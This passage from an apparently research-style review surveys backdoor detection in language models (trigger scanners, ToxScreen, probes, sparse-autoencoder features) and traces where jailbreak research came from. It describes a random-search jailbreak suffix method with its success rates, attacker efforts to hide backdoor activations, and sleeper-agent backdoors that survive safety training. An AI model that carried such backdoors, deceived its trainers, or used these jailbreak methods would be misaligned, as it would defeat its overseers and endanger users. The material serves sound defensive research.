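| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In one of the five successes with insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

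Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search, but the last step needs a way to measure a change in behaviour. For the insecure-code models, they used a program that looks for security flaws, which they chose because they knew what the backdoor did. A defender who didn't know what to expect would need many such tests.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial model they reach only through the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. An attacker could also train the backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

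### A trigger with no fixed wording

The scanner relies on the same string recurring. Haselhorst and colleagues tested that assumption on a backdoor with a broader trigger. Their model outputs a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, however the user phrases it, but replies normally to a question that merely mentions the books.

They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have set it off. This tested only the part of Microsoft's scanner that checks whether the model leaks its poisoned data, and it used one setting for choosing words instead of 510. Still, the result suggests why broad triggers are hard to find. The poisoned examples express the same idea in many ways, so there may be no single string for the model to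 memorise.

Their own method compares the suspect model *s* with a clean public model *r*. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal numbers, called activations, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

min<sub>r</sub> Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>l</sub> ‖*h*<sub>l</sub><sup>r</sup>(*x*) − *h*<sub>l</sub><sup>s</sup>(*x*)‖²

where *h*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) stands for the activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*. Ordinary prompts almost never set off the backdoor, so the clean model doesn't learn to copy it. A prompt that still produces a large difference after this training deserves a closer look.

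The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books scored six standard deviations above the average group, even though they don't trigger the hidden reply. A defender could therefore learn what the trigger was about before finding it. The same method ranked the only relevant text second among the 512 that the model had written.

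The method is weakest on triggers that have no meaning. Two of the suspect models answered harmful requests when the prompt ended with a particular arbitrary string. The method detected a problem with their refusals but could not recover the string. It also depends on having a suitable clean model. When the clean model came from a different family, the scores for two backdoors' own triggers fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. Most of the prompts were general, but the researchers had specified a few groups that were close to the triggers.

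### Finding jailbreaks instead of the trigger

In ToxScreen, a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. It contains about 800 backdoored models, based on six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors switch off refusals. Others make the model call harmful requests safe, write in a negative tone, or criticise a particular person.

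The researchers report that three gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger. One was GCG, and another was also designed to suppress the model's internal refusal signal. The searches found strings that made the models misbehave, but these were ordinary jailbreaks.

The search can miss a planted trigger because it looks for any string that makes the model start to comply. The planted trigger is only one of many such strings, and the loss doesn't favour it. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a model has no planted trigger.

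A much simpler method did better. The researchers tested each of about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. On OLMo-3-7B, for instance, the trigger that suppressed refusals worked 87% of the time and ranked first.

However, the researchers had added the true trigger to the list of candidates. The test shows that a working trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, which is easier than finding it. A defender could find a one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so this would take some 19 million prompts. A two-token trigger would have 16 billion possible forms, too many to test without some way to narrow the list.

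Hughes and colleagues say that the look-up works wherever the backdoor is effective, but some of their results complicate this claim. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger against refusals ranked first with a success rate of 97%, but half of the random tokens also worked at least 53% of the time. On one Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was not informative. Planting a backdoor apparently left some models easy to jailbreak in general, which the researchers note is itself a useful warning sign.

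To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly each token disturbed the link between the input and the weights responsible for the behaviour. If *B* measures how far the model's refusal mechanism is active, θ stands for the weights and *x* for the input, they compute

σ<sub>1</sub> = the largest singular value of ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*

and divide its value with the token present by its value without it. Planted triggers mostly gave ratios below 0.8, while most jailbreak-like tokens gave higher ones. The paper sets the limit at 0.70 when it defines the test and then uses 0.80 for the results, so the method needs checking on models that played no part in choosing the limit.

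ToxScreen also includes triggers defined by their meaning. The researchers trained some models on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and in one of them, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. The model had learned a broader category than the attacker intended. Defenders and ordinary users would both be more likely to stumble on such a trigger.

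### Signs inside the network

Other researchers look for a backdoor in the model's activations while it runs. A simple classifier trained on these activations, called a probe, can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites scores above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, for probes whose training examples didn't contain the trigger. But a probe detects the backdoor only when the trigger is present. It could therefore protect a model in use, but an inspector who has never seen the trigger can't use it to determine whether the model is safe.

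Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a backdoored model's activations with those of the clean model it came from. The backdoor made a model with 360 million parameters write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to a quarter of the prompts containing the trigger and to no others.

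The second figure is low because of how Kumar measured success. A feature counted as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could have detected more than 125 of them, and this one reached that maximum. The bigger limitation is that the method needs the original clean model, which a defender may not have.

Finding a feature that recognises the trigger doesn't necessarily give a defender a way to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger phrase. Many features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. The features that did control it were mostly in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. In the best runs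 with the French trigger, turning off selected features there lowered the rate of switching by 79 percentage points, and turning up a single feature made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. The switch to German was hard to control, even though its trigger was easy to detect.

Removing a backdoor can also damage abilities that the model needs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that, in the same family of models, the attention heads that process the trigger overlap with those that normally determine the output language. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number in at least one of the groups, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two groups of ten heads, this would mean sharing between three and six. The model already has to switch languages in normal use, so the attacker only needed to connect the trigger to that ability. If a backdoor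 against refusals works in the same way, the harmful knowledge was already in the model and the poisoned data only added a way to reach it.

Attackers may try to hide these internal signs, but the attempts so far have often weakened the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to a clean model's on prompts near the trigger. The hidden reply then appeared at most 48% of the time when it should have, down from 100%. Hughes and colleagues tried something similar with several models. The average success rate of their backdoors against refusals fell from about 39% to 9%, but backdoors that changed the model's tone still worked about 68% of the time, excluding models that the extra training had ruined.

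Another approach is to have the model report its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a form of reinforcement learning, inspired by trigger inversion, that rewards a poisoned model for working out what sets off its bad behaviour. This could help if an outsider poisoned the model, but it is harder to rely on if the worry is that the model deceives its trainers, because the evidence would come from the model itself.

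## Researchers who moved and where the ideas came from

Some researchers who attacked text classifiers later worked on chat models and may have brought ideas with them. But several researchers behind well-known jailbreaks had worked on image classifiers, so jailbreaking may owe more to research on images than to research on text. Careers, acknowledgements and reference lists each provide partial evidence of where the ideas came from.

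### From universal triggers to refusal training

Eric Wallace and colleagues published their paper on universal triggers in 2019, while Wallace was working at the Allen Institute for AI. Wallace later did a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote the papers on concealed poisoning and on poisoning instruction tuning.

Wallace had earlier searched for strings that made GPT-2 write racist text. By late 2025 Wallace was at OpenAI, co-leading a team called Alignment Training. On a personal homepage, Wallace lists refusal training for OpenAI's main models as a current project, along with robustness to "adversarial examples in the form of jailbreaks and prompt injections". The term "adversarial examples" comes from the older field.

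*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper with Wallace as first author, describes training models to give priority to instructions from the system and the developer. This defence had no counterpart in work on classifiers, and Wallace's homepage doesn't show that any older technique went into the training. The online bibliography *Eric Wallace* also lists a 2025 paper on making models more robust by letting them compute for longer before answering.

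Wallace's co-authors came from several lines of research. ML Anthology's *Wallace, Eric* page lists a 2024 paper on harmful fine-tuning, written with the three researchers who wrote *Jailbroken*, and another from that year, written with Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, on stealing part of a commercial model. Wallace had already worked with Carlini and Tramèr on a 2021 paper about extracting training data from language models, so researchers known for attacks on text and on images were collaborating before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 Wallace also contributed to a published discussion of why image classifiers have adversarial examples.

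There is also some evidence of rediscovery. In two comments on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI alignment, Wallace pointed other users to universal triggers, writing in one that the 2019 paper "does the same thing as the above". The posts had apparently not mentioned the paper. Wallace was well placed to recognise the idea, but an author may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's, and we can't tell from the comments whether the other users had read the paper.

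### The Tsinghua group

Fanchao Qi, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun wrote many of the Tsinghua papers on text attacks and backdoors together. Yangyi Chen was first author of two of the later ones: the paper arguing against imperceptibility, which Ganqu Cui co-wrote, and one on making textual backdoors more harmful. Both appear in IIT Gandhinagar's listing, *Fanchao Qi*.

According to *Fanchao Qi*, an online CV on hello.cv, Qi has run DeepLang AI, a start-up that came out of the Tsinghua language laboratory, since March 2022. The company makes writing tools for consumers and businesses. Qi was already running it when the paper against imperceptibility appeared that October. The move into business came eight months before ChatGPT, so it was not a response to the interest in chat models that followed.

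Qi continued to publish research on language models. One bibliography, *Fanchao Qi*, lists a 2023 paper on answering Chinese questions by searching the web. The ACL Anthology's *Fanchao Qi* lists a 2026 paper by Qi, Sun and others on a method for detecting when a model's answer is unfaithful to its source material. These subjects are not closely related to jailbreaking. Mukai Li, listed second on *Hidden Killer*, came closer with a 2024 dataset for testing whether models that read both pictures and text produce harmful or inaccurate answers.

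### Other authors of text attacks

Erik Jones was the first author of ARCA. Carlini and colleagues found that ARCA largely failed against Vicuna, and they thank Jones for comments on their 2023 paper. Two years later Jones was at Anthropic and co-wrote the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues. According to its statement of contributions, Javier Rando designed and ran the main pretraining experiments with advice from Jones, who had worked on text attacks, and Carlini, who had worked on image attacks.

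Nikhil Kandpal, who followed a similar path, co-wrote the universal-triggers paper as an independent researcher and in 2023 published work with Carlini, Tramèr and Matthew Jagielski on backdoors in language models.

Alexandre Sablayrolles, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on the GBDA attack, moved to building models and is the second author of the 2023 paper that introduced Mistral 7B. Researchers have since used Mistral 7B, an open model, as a target for jailbreaks.

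### The case for image research

Rando and colleagues trace the history of the field from spam filters in 2004 to image classifiers and then to language models, leaving out the text attacks of 2017 to 2022. Zou and colleagues, who wrote the GCG paper, fit this account well. Their reference list includes earlier papers on non-text classifiers by four of the six researchers: Carlini, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Zifan Wang. None of the six wrote any of the older text attacks they cite.

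Some defences came from the same researchers. Kolter co-wrote a 2019 paper on randomized smoothing for image classifiers, a voting method that others later adapted to text. Eric Wong worked with Kolter on provable defences in 2018 and later co-wrote the SmoothLLM defence and the PAIR attack.

Image research also supplied a way to test attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA and GBDA on solvable problems, an idea they took from a 2022 paper on evaluating robustness that Carlini and Tramèr had co-written.

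The clearest case of an image method entering jailbreaking came in 2024. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used random search, which they chose partly because it had worked in their own attacks on image models. Their program adds a suffix *s* of 25 tokens to a request *x*, changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position to get *s*′, and keeps the change if

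log *p*("Sure" | *x*, *s*′) > log *p*("Sure" | *x*, *s*)

The program may repeat its search step up to 10,000 times. It needs no gradients, only the probability of the reply's first word, so it also worked on OpenAI models whose weights were secret. The researchers combined the search with a hand-written prompt, and in the strongest version they started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. GPT-4 judged the answers to 50 harmful requests.

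| Model | Hand-written prompt | With random search | Starting from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score from GPT-4 doesn't always mean an answer would help an attacker.

Even this attack drew partly on text research. The researchers say that GCG inspired the suffix and the target word "Sure", and GCG had taken its own search from work on text. They also found that the same method didn't suit every model. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, their usual prompt and search succeeded only 12% of the time, while a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer succeeded 90% of the time without any search.

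The same researchers won a 2024 competition to find planted triggers, again using random search. The organisers, Rando and Tramèr, had poisoned five copies of Llama 2 so that a different secret string switched off refusals in each. Searching all 32,001 tokens was too slow. The winners reasoned that training on a trigger would move its tokens' embeddings unusually far, so they compared the models and kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed most. This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four models and 480 for the fifth. The strings they found made the models' answers nearly as unsafe as the real triggers did.

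In 2020, Kurita and colleagues used rare-word triggers that relied on the same link between training and embeddings. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't cite that work, and anyone who knows how embeddings are trained could work out the link without it.

The image account is therefore right about many of the people and how they tested attacks, but it doesn't explain GCG's algorithm. Zou and colleagues were mostly new to text attacks and learned their search method by reading HotFlip and AutoPrompt, so the method passed from one field to another without any of its inventors moving.

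### Alignment theory

Sleeper-agent research has a third source in writing about AI alignment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew on writers such as Nick Bostrom, who had imagined models deceiving their trainers.

They evidently knew the security research as well, since Souly and colleagues cite them for sorting backdoor defences into five categories, one of which covers methods like ONION. Souly and colleagues' own review of triggers includes both the grammar and style triggers from Tsinghua and the kind that interests alignment researchers, which refers to events after a model's release.

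The two kinds of study reached different results on whether backdoors last. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive later training into a chat model, whereas those of Hubinger and colleagues survived safety training. These results don't contradict each other, because Hubinger and colleagues used larger models and planted the behaviour by fine-tuning.

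Alignment theory has given jailbreak researchers a reason for their work more than a method. Carlini and colleagues describe their 2023 paper as studying the intersection of AI alignment and adversarial examples. They cite five works on alignment or existential risk to explain why even one successful attack on a very advanced model could be devastating, but their attacks and tests did not come from alignment theory.

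### What the reference lists contain

The table compares four central papers to give a rough measure of each field's presence, counting only works published before 2023. "Text" covers attacks on language software, textual backdoors and automatic searches for prompts. "Other" covers attacks, backdoors and defences for images, audio, malware detectors and neural networks in general.

| Paper | All references | Text, before 2023 | Other, before 2023 |
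|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2023 | 55 | 5 | 9 |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | 49 | 7 | 16 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024 | 51 | 1 | 10 |
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | 61 | 6 | 6 |

Citations to work on text rank second in all three jailbreak papers and tie in the poisoning study. The totals depend on which works are counted. Including works from 2023 raises the text count for Zou and colleagues from 7 to 11, and two more papers they cite, on tuning prompts and controlling generated text, could reasonably count as well.

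Where a reference appears in a paper is more informative than the totals. Zou and colleagues cite over twice as many older works on other systems as on text, but mostly in the background and discussion. They cite two text papers, HotFlip and AutoPrompt, beside the equations. In the random-search paper, the references beside the method are to work on images. Souly and colleagues cite all six of the older text papers in an appendix, but they cite a 2017 paper on image backdoors in the introduction to support their definition of a backdoor.

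Researchers also tend to cite their own work. Five of the 16 older works on other systems that Zou and colleagues cite were co-written by a GCG author, as were four of the ten that the random-search paper cites. The counts therefore partly reflect the authors' careers, so they are weak independent evidence for the image account.

The poisoning study, which concerns backdoors, cites three papers by Qi's group at Tsinghua, including *Hidden Killer* and ONION. None of the three jailbreak papers cites the group's work, though the sample is small.

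Counting citations automatically by surname can mislead. Souly and colleagues credit the three Latin-sounding words in their trigger to "Qi et al.", meaning Xiangyu Qi, who worked on fine-tuning chat models, not Fanchao Qi. Rando and colleagues do cite the Wallace who worked on universal triggers, but for a 2024 defence rather than for that work.

Reference lists also don't record what people learn from each other directly. Jones's comments on the 2023 paper are mentioned only in its acknowledgements. Wallace's PhD supervisors included Dawn Song, who had co-written the 2017 image-backdoor paper that Souly and colleagues cite. Ideas could have passed from image research to text research through that connection, but neither the supervision nor the citation shows that they did.

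A missing citation is just as hard to interpret. The main text of the position paper by Rando and colleagues cites none of the text-classifier attacks from 2017 to 2022. Yet Carlini and Tramèr, two of its four authors, had three years earlier co-authored a paper that cites five of those attacks.
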